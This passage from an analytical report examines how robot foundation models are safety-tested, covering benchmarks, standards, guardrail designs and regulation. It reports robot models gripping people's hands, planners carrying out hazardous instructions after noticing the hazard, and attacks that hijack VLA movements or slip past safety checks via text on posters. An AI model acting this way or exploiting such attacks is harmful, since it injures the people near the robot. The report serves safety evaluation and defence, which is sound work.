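$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta_A - \theta_B)}}.$$

A model with a one-point lead wins about 73% of the time. Atreya and colleagues add terms for each task's difficulty, because a comparison gives little information when the task is far too hard or too easy for both models.

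The formula uses only the difference between two models' scores, so the scores measure how the models compare with each other, and the top-ranked model could still perform badly. π0-FAST-DROID ranked first of the seven, but it averaged 42.3% in the Pennsylvania kitchen and sometimes gripped people's hands.

The project does take precautions for its equipment. Before a new model joins the pool, a specially trained evaluator runs it in a few scenes, ready to step in if the model might damage the robot. Atreya and colleagues compare this person to the test driver of an autonomous car. The project could count how often the evaluator had to step in with almost no extra work, and publishing that count would be a useful safety result.

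The evaluators' written comments may hold more safety information than the scores. In 11% of comparisons, the evaluator's preference did not match the progress scores. One evaluator gave both models credit for moving a computer mouse but preferred the one that hadn't dropped it. Another marked a model down because it kept grabbing a cup after finishing the task. Someone could search the comments on all 612 comparisons for words like "hit" and "dropped" and then watch the matching videos.

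RoboArena is only partly an outside test. Pertsch, Finn and Levine, who worked on it, also co-wrote the π0 paper, and some other contributors work for NVIDIA. Blind comparison greatly reduces the risk that these ties affected the ranking. RoboArena is also not fully separate from the Pennsylvania trials, since several researchers took part in both. All seven models in the first round were built on π0 or its backbone, PaliGemma, so the ranking doesn't cover GR00T or the Chinese models.

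### Collisions in simulation

Most systematic counts of collisions come from simulation, where the software can record every contact and nobody gets hurt. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (Li, Yin and colleagues, 2026) surveys this work and the wider range of hazards. Some are familiar from factory robots, such as an arm that enters a worker's space. Others come from the learned model, which may detect an object that isn't there or make a small mistake early in a long task that leads to larger ones. Training demonstrations often come from many unchecked sources, and somebody could tamper with them. A safety check can also be correct but too slow to prevent an accident.

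Of the 17 safety benchmarks in the survey's table, 15 run only in simulation. The other two, BadRobot and RoboPAIR, study attacks on robots controlled by language models. So no benchmark in the table tests the safety of a VLA on a physical robot. The lack of better measurements makes GRASP Lab's informal remarks about hands more valuable.

VLA-Arena comes closest to a general test of unsafe contact. It has 170 tasks at several difficulty levels, and safety is one of its four parts. Li and colleagues found that leading VLAs took too little account of safety constraints and tended to memorise their training tasks instead of learning skills that carry over to new ones. This is a useful warning, but a buyer would still need to know what each model hit and how hard.

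The survey also describes how researchers usually calculate a collision rate. If run $i$ has $c_i$ collisions and lasts $T_i$ time steps, the rate over $N$ runs is

$$\text{CR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{c_i}{T_i}.$$

This formula makes the rate depend on the length of the run. If a robot hits a person once in a run of 100 steps, its rate for that run is 1%. If it moves more slowly and takes 400 steps, the same collision gives a rate of 0.25%. A robot that freezes at the start scores zero. The rate also treats all collisions as equally severe, as Li and colleagues point out. For a robot near people, the number of runs with a collision and the force of the worst collision would be easier to interpret.

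A second measure in the survey, the safety violation rate, is the share of runs with at least one unsafe action. It avoids the problem of slow runs but depends on the tester's list of unsafe actions. For example, if the list includes only touching a laptop, a robot that knocks over the coffee next to the laptop is not counted as unsafe.

In some of these simulated tests, the models fail most of the time. VLATest ran seven VLAs on four tasks while varying the lighting, camera position, objects and wording of the instructions. Average success rates on the four tasks were 12.4%, 6.0%, 1.2% and 0.5%. When so few runs succeed, a safety test has to record what happens in the failed runs.

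### Harmful instructions

Chen and colleagues' experiment with paired scenes is still the most direct test of whether VLAs carry out harmful instructions. Most other work tests language models that plan a robot's actions while other software controls the movement. These tests cover only the planning part of a robot system, but they are relevant because several developers combine a VLA with a planner.

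SafeAgentBench has 750 tasks in ten hazard categories. It tested eight planning systems in simulation, and even the most cautious refused only 10% of plainly hazardous instructions. One such instruction was to put bread on the stove and turn the stove on. Some people would consider that a fire hazard and others a poor way to make toast, so disagreement about what counts as harmful may explain part of the low refusal rate, but it is unlikely to explain all of it.

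AgentSafe, with 1,350 hazardous tasks, tests separately whether a system notices a hazard, plans around it and acts safely. Many systems noticed the hazard and then planned the task anyway. Sun and colleagues found that the model most often misidentified the object and so missed the hazard. These results differ somewhat, but the two studies used different systems and tasks, so both may be right. Better cameras would help a system identify objects but would not stop it from planning a task it has already noticed is hazardous.

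VLAs also seem to have trouble doing nothing. When GRASP Lab typed a string of random letters, π0-FAST-DROID picked up a marker pen. Pens make up about a sixth of the objects in the DROID data, so the model apparently defaulted to a familiar action. A language model's summary of RoboArena evaluators' comments on the same VLA lists "deliberate inaction" among the things it does badly. Another benchmark, ICBench, keeps the scene the same and changes the instruction so that it contradicts what the robot sees. Li and colleagues describe the problem as visual habits overriding the words.

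None of these tests involved harmful requests, but a model that can't stay still when given a meaningless instruction seems unlikely to refuse a dangerous one. Before attempting a full refusal test, testers could easily tell the robot to wait, or give it no sensible instruction, and count how often it moves.

Deliberate attacks have also worked. According to Li and colleagues, attackers have been able to make commonly used VLAs produce any movement within their range, often with lasting effects. Other attacks have lowered a VLA's task success rate by up to 100%. Attacks on each of three robots controlled by language models succeeded 100% of the time.

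### How Toyota tested its own models

In *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (2025), the Toyota Research Institute tested its own robot foundation models, which it calls "large behavior models." This was not an outside test, but it shows how much care a reliable result takes. Toyota wanted to know whether training one model on many tasks beats training a separate model from scratch for each. It ran 1,800 trials on real robots and more than 47,000 in simulation.

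For the real trials, Toyota grouped the runs into bundles. In each bundle, every model attempted the same starting arrangement of objects once, in random order, and the evaluator didn't know which model was running. Between runs, the evaluator reset the scene by matching the live camera picture to a transparent image of the starting arrangement. These steps keep any one model from being favored by the morning light or a slightly easier layout.

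Each model did 50 real runs per task and condition, and usually 200 in simulation. A short calculation shows why this matters. Suppose that one model has a true success rate of 50% and another has 70%. With $n$ runs each, the standard error of the difference between their measured rates is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{n} + \frac{0.7 \times 0.3}{n}}.$$

| Runs per model | Standard error | True difference in standard errors |
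|---|---|---|
| 10 | 21 points | 0.9 |
| 50 | 10 points | 2.1 |
| 200 | 5 points | 4.2 |

The developers' papers commonly run each model ten times, and with so few runs, chance can easily hide or reverse a 20-point difference. Toyota warns that many robotics papers may be "measuring statistical noise" for this reason. It also used stricter statistical tests when it compared several models at once. Three models make three pairs to compare, so Toyota allowed each comparison only a third of the usual 5% chance of a false alarm.

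The evaluators answered yes-or-no questions about each run, such as whether the robot had grasped the apple or dropped it. Other people then checked about 27% of nearly 2,700 real runs. They disagreed with the original verdict on success in 2.3% of cases and with individual answers in 6.3%. Developers would need a similar check to know whether their own error rates are this low.

After the tests, Toyota also found that a mistake in its code had scaled some of the training data with the wrong settings. Repeating all the real trials would have cost too much, so Toyota ran a smaller comparison in simulation, which showed that the mistake had little effect under normal conditions. The paper discloses the problem.

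The main result was that models trained on many tasks and then fine-tuned did better overall than models trained from scratch, and needed only a third to a fifth as much data for the new task. Some of the failures are also relevant to safety. In one simulated task, turning a cup upside down, the robot never moved in 89 of 200 runs. Toyota also tried removing the nearly motionless frames at the start of its demonstrations, much as X Square Robot does throughout its data. This helped the single-task models start moving, but made the model trained on many tasks more likely to start a task nobody had asked for. A developer would want to know this before using such a filter on a robot that works near people.

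The study rigorously measures capability, reporting success and completed steps. Toyota's controller handles collision avoidance separately. In one task, the robot cores an apple, takes a knife out of its sheath, slices the apple, wipes the blade and puts the knife away. The evaluators already answered a list of questions about each run, and could have added one about whether the knife came near anything it shouldn't. Even then, 50 runs without an accident would be consistent with a true accident rate of up to about 6%, which is far too high for a robot using a knife.

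### Where simulation and real robots agree and clash

Much of the safety evidence comes from simulation, so it matters how well simulated results match results on real robots. Simulation seems fairly reliable for ranking models by capability. NVIDIA reports that rankings from RoboLab, its simulated benchmark with three sets of trials, correlate strongly with RoboArena's rankings on real robots.

| Model | Set of 420 | Set of 840 | Set of 220 |
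|---|---|---|---|
| π0-FAST | 23.3% | 8.8% | 6.4% |
| GR00T N1.6 | 10.0% | 5.0% | 2.7% |
| π0 | 6.4% | 1.9% | 0.5% |

π0-FAST beats the original π0 in both benchmarks. NVIDIA was testing a competitor's models here as well as its own, but it put GR00T N1.6 below π0-FAST, so there is little reason to suspect that it tilted the test in its favour.

Simulated and real success rates can be strongly correlated and still differ. If every model succeeded twice as often on real robots as in simulation, the correlation would be perfect, but every simulated rate would be half the real one. Robbyant's LingBot-VLA, for example, did far better in simulation than on real robots. RoboLab's simulated rates may instead be too low, since π0-FAST's are at or below the 19 to 29% that its DROID version reached in the Pennsylvania kitchen. In both comparisons, the simulated and real tasks differ, so neither gives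 a factor for converting simulated rates to real ones.

Toyota's study allows a fairer comparison because it used some of the same tasks in simulation and on real robots. Fine-tuned models were better overall in both settings. Models without fine-tuning matched the single-task models in simulation but did worse on real robots in normal conditions. Two tasks also went better on the real robot than in simulation. For one of them, turning a mug upright, the simulator's time limit was probably too short. The difference on the other, putting a kiwi in the centre of the table, remained unexplained.

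High simulated scores can also come from memorisation. Li and colleagues criticise the original LIBERO, which many developers use, because its test scenes are nearly identical to its training scenes. They consider many reported scores above 90% misleading. A model that has memorised where a bowl is will look precise and safe in these tests, but not if the bowl is moved.

Simulated safety rankings may not be as trustworthy as the capability rankings. Chen and colleagues found that more capable models completed more unsafe tasks, so a ranking by success may be roughly the reverse of a ranking by safety. How hard an arm presses on a finger also depends on details of contact that a simulation can get wrong and still show correctly whether a cup reached a tray. The obvious remedy is to repeat a sample of the collision tests on a real arm with a force sensor. Li and colleagues list the transfer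 from simulation to reality as an open problem for safety evaluation.

### Fitness for factories

*A Factory-Floor Deployment Case Study of VLA Pipelines for Industrial Packaging Task* (2026) describes how Siemens, a potential user of these models, tried to adapt π0.5 to a single job at a factory in Erlangen, Germany. The robot has to pick a transparent bag of accessories from a messy pile and push it into the remaining space in a cardboard package, low enough for the package to close. Siemens went through repeated rounds of fine-tuning and trials for this one task, and it says the reliability that real deployment demands often limits the practical use of VLAs.

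In *Robotic Foundation Models for Industrial Control*, Kube, Hadwiger and Meisen (2026) drew up 149 criteria for industrial use, including safety, reaction time and the cost of integration, and applied each one to 324 models. This required 48,276 decisions, too many to make by hand, so they used language models and checked a portion of the answers against expert judgement. Two of the three researchers work for Siemens.

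Even the highest-rated models met only a fraction of the criteria. They tended to do well in one or two areas and poorly in the rest, so a factory can't assume the top-rated model is safe as well as fast. Kube and colleagues conclude that progress now depends less on better benchmark results than on building safety, real-time operation and the other requirements into systems that others can audit.

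The assessment rates models without running them, and its method is deliberately conservative, so a model probably gets no credit for a precaution its developer never wrote down. This limits the assessment as a measure of safety, because some of the low scores may reflect poor documentation.

### Models that outsiders cannot test

| Model | Who can test it |
|---|---|
| π0, π0.5, the GR00T N1 series, and the five Chinese models | Anyone with a suitable robot, within the licence |
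| π0.7 | Possibly customers in Physical Intelligence's beta service |
| GR00T 2 | NVIDIA's partners, such as Foxconn, until NVIDIA releases the weights |
| Gemini Robotics On-Device 2 | "Trusted testers" chosen by Google DeepMind |
| Figure's Helix and Helix 02, and the model in Tesla's Optimus | Only people whom Figure or Tesla lets use its robots |

Because Physical Intelligence's model is open, universities can test it, and the company gets bad publicity when the model grips somebody's hand in a university kitchen. Figure can't get bad publicity from this kind of test because no university can run Helix. That does not show that Helix is safer, and Physical Intelligence deserves some credit for making the test possible.

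A company could allow outside tests without releasing its model's weights. In RoboArena, the models run on remote servers, and the evaluators only send images and receive commands. This would suit Physical Intelligence's newer models, and perhaps Google DeepMind's, if they can control a DROID arm. Network delay caused little trouble in RoboArena's slow tabletop tasks, but it would distort a test of how fast the robot reacts to a person.

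Remote access wouldn't help much with Figure or Tesla, because their models control the companies' own humanoids. An outside laboratory would need the robot, a crash dummy or force sensor, and permission to publish the results. BMW had Figure's robots in its plant for 11 months, so it may already know a good deal about how they behave near people. An independent impact test on Figure 02 could settle part of the dispute between Figure and Robert Gruendel by measuring how hard the robot hits.

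## Whether safety claims belong in the model's report or the robot's

An impact test measures a whole robot, and the same model on a lighter or slower body would give a different result. Developers can therefore reasonably question whether safety claims belong in a model's report.

### The case for short model reports

The developer of a downloadable model does not control the robot's body, load, or surroundings. Makers of industrial robot arms have long had a similar problem, because they often sell an arm without knowing whether the customer will use it to stack boxes or weld cars.

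The main standard for industrial robots is ISO 10218, from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). Part 1, ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements* (2025), treats a robot arm as "partly completed machinery". Part 2 (ISO, 2025) covers the arm together with its gripper, its program, the objects it handles and the equipment around it. It shows that the same kind of job can carry very different risks by comparing handling a small, hot metal bolt with handling a large box of paper tissues. ISO also avoids the popular term "collaborative robot", because engineers can validate only a complete application as safe for working alongside people. An arm at least has known motors and a known weight, so it makes even less sense to call a file of model weights safe on its own.

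Under ISO 10218, the company that installs the robot assesses the risks, reduces them through design and protective devices, and then checks that these measures work. It can put up a fence, or it can let people come close to a robot that limits its force, or that slows and stops as they approach. For a robot that stops, the installer has to work out how far away the person must be when the stop begins. In simplified form, this distance is

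$$S = v_h\,(t_r + t_s) + v_r\,t_r + d_s + C,$$

where $v_h$ and $v_r$ are the speeds of the person and the robot, $t_r$ is the reaction time of the protective system, $t_s$ and $d_s$ are the time and distance the robot needs to brake, and $C$ is an allowance for reaching hands and measurement errors. Suppose a person walks at 1.6 metres per second towards an arm moving at 1 metre per second. If the protective system reacts in 0.1 seconds and the arm brakes in 0.2 seconds over 10 centimetres, the distance is 68 centimetres plus the allowance.

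The formula has no term for the model. If separate hardware detects the person and enforces the speed limit and the stop, the formula gives the same distance whether the arm runs π0.7, GR00T or a hand-written program. A collision rate measured in the model developer's laboratory would not change this calculation, and it could mislead a buyer whose arm is heavier than the one tested.

### Halos for Robotics

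NVIDIA sells a product built on this view. Its launch post for Halos for Robotics describes a computer with a "safety island", a part of the chip with its own power, clocks and connections, physically isolated from the part that runs the AI. A crash in a large model therefore shouldn't disable the robot's stop function.

In one example, cameras in a warehouse watch an autonomous forklift load a trailer. The forklift's own sensors can mistake the trailer walls for obstacles, which makes it crawl or stop. When the forklift is inside the trailer and the cameras show nobody in the loading area, Halos mutes the forklift's onboard safety system. It reactivates that system as soon as a worker enters or if the images become unreliable. A separate monitor checks for blocked cameras, failed lights and other conditions unlike the training data.

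TÜV Rheinland, a certification company, inspected this safety concept. The design is sensible, but it depends on the cameras detecting every worker, and NVIDIA's post gives no figure for how often they miss one. A customer would need that figure for the lighting and blind corners in its own warehouse.

NVIDIA also runs an inspection laboratory with 43 member companies, most of them in robotics. Its staff check that a company has integrated Halos correctly, and an outside body such as UL Solutions then certifies the whole system. The outside certifier matters because NVIDIA would otherwise be judging the use of its own product. Agility, which makes the humanoid Digit, is using both Halos and the laboratory.

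### What the standards cover

ISO 10218 applies to workplaces that exclude the public and does not address the risks of a robot that moves around. ISO 13482, the standard for service robots, does not address industrial sites, so neither standard fully covers a humanoid in a factory. BSI, the British standards body, published a proposal for a new standard to close this gap, and ISO is now drafting it as ISO 25785-1. The draft, *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*, covers robots that need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power. A later second part will cover installing them.

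ISO is revising the 2014 edition of ISO 13482 as *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots*, which covers homes, shops and other non-industrial places. It is also working on ISO 25874, *Robotics — Safety requirements*, for rules common to industrial and service robots.

| Standard | Robots covered | Status |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 10218, Parts 1 and 2 | Industrial robots and their installations | New editions published in 2025 |
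| ISO 13482 | Service robots for personal and commercial use | 2014 edition; its replacement was a final draft in June 2026 |
| ISO 25785-1 | Industrial robots that balance actively, including humanoids | Committee draft under review in June 2026 |
| ISO 25874 | Both industrial and service robots | Working draft |

In June 2026, ISO had no finished standard designed for factory humanoids such as Digit or Figure 02. This weakens the argument that the robot's safety assessment will cover whatever the model's report leaves out, at least until ISO finishes the standard it is developing.

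### Bleach in the soup

A force limiter cannot detect that a robot cook is adding bleach to soup. ISO 10218 wouldn't help either, because it excludes household use, food processing, and dangerous loads such as acids and bases. These exclusions are reasonable for a factory standard, but they mean that a model developer cannot rely on ISO 10218 to address such hazards.

*Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2026) divides robot safety into three kinds. Action safety means staying within physical limits, such as limits on force and joint movement. Decision safety means choosing actions that are appropriate in context, such as not putting a soft toy on a hot stove. Human-centred safety means behaving in ways that people can predict, understand and trust to the right degree. Action and decision safety correspond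 closely to physical and semantic safety. Human-centred safety adds cases such as a robot that obeys every force limit but moves so unexpectedly that someone steps back into a hot oven.

Kim and colleagues argue that no single mechanism can provide all three. A physical filter cannot recognise when handing over a knife is dangerous, and a model that reasons about meaning cannot react fast enough to prevent a collision. They also argue that training the VLA to be safe isn't enough, because nothing would stop the arm if the model met a hazard it hadn't learned. This partly supports short model reports, since a robot maker needs outside protection however well the model behaves. But Kim and colleagues also want checks on what an action means, which someone has to build and test. They argue from hypothetical examples and report no trials.

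In an essay announcing Convergent Robotics, a laboratory for attacking robot models to find their weaknesses, Alt, Burns-Mill and Nelson describe a robot that hands a knife to a toddler. The handover may be slow and gentle, and the injury comes later. They claim existing standards cover only cases with "immediate harm on impact".

A 2024 draft of the new ISO 13482, *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots*, covers battery hazards, mental stress and data privacy, and has a clause headed "Autonomous decisions and actions". A robot's decision to give a toddler a knife could well fall under that clause. But the clause is only about a page long, so it can hardly contain a detailed test for such hazards, and a robot maker would probably have to devise one.

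Alt and colleagues point out that nobody can list every safe and unsafe situation in a kitchen with a child in it. This is a fair objection to demanding complete safety claims from model developers, but developers can still report results on a limited set of clear cases, such as the paired scenes that Chen and colleagues used for *HazardArena*.

### What a robot maker needs to know about the model

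Even a maker who takes full responsibility for the robot needs to know how the model fails. Under the 2024 draft of ISO 13482, the maker decides how reliable a protective function has to be by estimating how severe the harm could be, how likely it is, and whether people could avoid it. The model's developer may have watched thousands of failed runs, so it often knows more about the likelihood than anyone else.

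Suppose the model attempts a dangerous movement $\lambda$ times per hour and the protective system misses a share $m$ of these attempts. The rate of unprotected attempts is then

$$R = \lambda m.$$

A fleet of 100 robots might work 2,000 hours each per year, with a protective system that misses one dangerous attempt in 1,000. About two attempts a year get through if the model attempts a dangerous movement once every 100 hours, and about 200 if it does so every hour. The maker therefore needs at least a rough estimate of $\lambda$, the rate of these attempts, to tell whether its protective system is good enough.

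The manufacturer should still measure this rate on its own robot, but rare failures take hundreds of hours to find, so the model developer's results would be a useful start.

ISO 10218-1 is a useful precedent. An arm manufacturer knows no more about the final installation than NVIDIA knows about the final robot, and ISO regards the arm as incomplete. Yet the standard includes a mandatory method for measuring stopping time and distance, a force test for one class of robots, and several pages on the information the manufacturer must give customers. A model developer could likewise report measurements from its own test robot and state the test conditions.

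| Evidence | From the model developer | From the robot maker or installer |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful instructions | Share attempted on a test robot | The same test after further training, with all checks switched on |
| Failures | Kinds and frequency, including collisions and interventions | Which failures could injure someone with this body and load |
| Timing | Computing delay and length of each action chunk | Total stopping time and distance |
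| Contact force and falls | Results from the test robot, labelled as such | Results at the highest speed and load |
| Place of use | Conditions of the tests | People, layout and rules at the site |

Figure and Tesla make both the model and the robot, so most of both columns would fall to them.

This information doesn't always have to be public. For example, NVIDIA shares its application note on the safe use of Halos only with companies that sign a confidentiality agreement. That can work for a model sold to a handful of robot makers, but it works badly for π0 or GR00T N1.7, because anyone can download the weights and the developer may never learn who did.

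### Who pays for the missing tests

The Physical AI Safety Institute's *The Case for Physical AI Safety* reports that companies building robot foundation models and humanoids had raised more than $18.7 billion by mid-2026. It adds that, to the institute's knowledge, dedicated funding for physical AI safety "rounds to zero".

The contrast is less exact than it sounds. The institute is a new non-profit seeking donations, so it has an interest in showing a large gap. About $10.8 billion of the total went to companies focused on humanoids, which also pay for motors, hands and factories. Another $1.23 billion went to World Labs, for which robotics is one of several uses. The zero presumably leaves out safety staff inside companies, such as the engineers who built Halos.

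The narrower claim that independent research on the safety of robot models gets very little money is still plausible. Even $18.7 million would be only 0.1% of the amount raised.

The institute expects developers to fix ordinary failures because customers won't accept a robot that fails a fifth of the time. It worries more about models that do well in tests and then cause unexpected harm in use. Relying on customer pressure seems reasonable for failures like dropped cups, but it may be too optimistic for rare injuries. Customers may buy a robot that burns somebody once in 10,000 tasks because they wouldn't see the problem in a normal trial period.

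The institute also expects many robot models to run on the robot itself. A company that runs a chat model on its own servers can watch for misuse and change the safeguards the same day. The developer of a model on a customer's robot has fewer chances to correct mistakes after release, so testing beforehand matters more.

### A second model to judge meaning

A good reply to the bleach example is that the VLA doesn't need knowledge of bleach if another model checks its plan before the robot carries it out. Kim and colleagues call this check a decision gate. It can reject the plan or prompt the user to clarify. An action gate then enforces physical limits on whatever the robot does next.

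Ando, who works at Panasonic, suggests something similar in *A Roadmap for Physical AI Foundation Models in Robotics*. Robots would treat a VLA's output as a proposal with a stated purpose, stated limits and a safe fallback, which expires after, say, half a second. The robot's own controllers would keep the final authority to stop.

The two gates have to work together. Kim and colleagues imagine a robot carrying a hot pan when a child walks towards its path. A simple rule against hot objects near children would make the robot stop with the pan still in its hand. In their design, the robot keeps 1 metre away from the child rather than the usual 0.3, slows down, and puts the pan somewhere farther away. If the robot cannot keep that distance, the decision gate rejects the plan or refers the decision to a person.

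A checking model adds less protection if it makes the same mistakes as the VLA. Suppose the VLA carries out 10% of harmful instructions and the checking model approves 10% of them. If their errors are independent, 1% get through, but if both models overlook the same hazards, up to 10% can. Kim and colleagues warn that even models from different companies can make the same mistakes, because they may share training data. Reports should therefore state how often the checking model misses harmful actions that this particular VLA attempts.

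It would again take 299 trials with no failures to show with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of harmful instructions get through. The trials should include varied wordings, scenes in which only the camera reveals the hazard, and deliberate attacks. Alt and colleagues mention real-world trials in which text on posters and bags got past a robot's language-based safety mechanisms.

False alarms need the same attention. If the checking model wrongly blocks 1% of harmless tasks, a home robot that does 50 tasks a day will stop unnecessarily about every other day. If one request in 10,000 is harmful, there will be about 100 false alarms for every harmful request, and many owners would look for a way to switch the check off. Safety measures can also reduce performance in other ways. Alt and colleagues report that on the IS-Bench benchmark, making models reason about safety improved their safety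 but substantially reduced their capabilities. A developer should therefore publish the success rate with the check switched on.

The checking model also has to be fast enough, or the robot has to do something safe while it waits. Kim and colleagues suggest that the action gate could make cautious adjustments in the meantime, such as slowing the arm. A test report should give the delay and describe what the robot did with any object it was holding when the check rejected the plan. The developer would need to repeat the test after each update to either model, since an update can change the result.

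### Why language-model developers publish more

Developers of language models work under company frameworks, public commitments and laws that mostly don't cover robot models. OpenAI and Anthropic tie their releases to frameworks they wrote themselves, so their system cards are partly meant to show that they followed them. Sixteen companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, promised to publish such frameworks when they signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul in May 2024. Physical Intelligence, Figure and Tesla did not sign.

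California has since turned part of this into law. SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of models trained with more than $10^{26}$ computing operations. When they deploy a new model, they must publish a report that includes its intended uses and restrictions, which can be a system card. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a safety framework and summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments, and disclose how much outside evaluators were involved.

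Robot models are far too small for this law. A common estimate of training compute is $6ND$, where $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of tokens, the small pieces of data on which a model trains. For a model with 7 billion parameters, about the size of Figure's Helix, reaching the threshold would take

$$D = \frac{10^{26}}{6 \times 7 \times 10^{9}} \approx 2.4 \times 10^{15}$$

tokens. Large language models typically train on tens of trillions, roughly a hundred times fewer. π0.7 and GR00T N1 are smaller than Helix. Google, NVIDIA and Tesla all exceed the revenue threshold, but that alone doesn't bring a small robot model under the law.

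New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027 and, after amendments, uses the same compute threshold, so it doesn't cover these models either. Both laws focus on catastrophic risks, which SB 53 defines as those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. A robot scalding one person would fall far short of that definition, even if its model met the compute threshold.

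The EU AI Act sets a much lower bar for general-purpose models. The European Commission's indicative criteria are that the model was trained with more than $10^{23}$ operations and can generate language, or images or video from text. Some VLAs might meet the compute criterion if their backbone's training counts. But a company that adapts another developer's general-purpose model normally takes on the Act's duties for such models only if its own training uses more than a third of the original compute. A VLA that outputs only movements fails the second criterion. π0.5, which writes its subtasks as text, and GR00T 2, which predicts video, are harder to classify.

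If a robot model did qualify, its developer would have to publish a summary of its training data and explain the model's capabilities and limitations to companies that build on it. That explanation is close to what robot makers need, but it doesn't have to be public, and the Act exempts developers of most freely licensed open models from providing it.

Alt and colleagues write that the EU AI Act treats most advanced physical AI as high-risk. The text adopted in 2024 is narrower for machinery. It treats AI as high-risk only if the AI is a product or a safety component of one, and that product needs an outside assessment under EU product law. The duties for high-risk AI concern the finished system and don't include publishing its test results.

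The EU Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027, covers robots most directly, including those sold for homes. Manufacturers must assess the risks, keep a technical file, and give buyers instructions that describe the remaining risks. If an autonomous machine relies on sensor data for safety-related operations, the file should also describe the system's capabilities, limitations and testing where appropriate. Authorities can demand the file, but manufacturers don't have to publish it.

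The Regulation can also cover software sold separately, if the seller designed it to perform a safety function. NVIDIA's disclaimer for GR00T suggests that the model would not qualify, in which case the Regulation would cover it only as part of a robot.

| Law | Reaches these robot models? | What developers must publish |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Almost certainly not | A report at deployment; from large developers, also a framework and risk summaries |
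| New York's RAISE Act | Almost certainly not | Similar to SB 53 |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Probably not, if they output only movements | A summary of the training data |
| EU Machinery Regulation | Mainly as part of a finished robot | No test results; buyers get instructions |

A company that sells a GR00T-based robot in the EU will therefore have to tell its customers about the remaining risks, while NVIDIA will probably have no legal duty to publish the failures it saw in its own tests.
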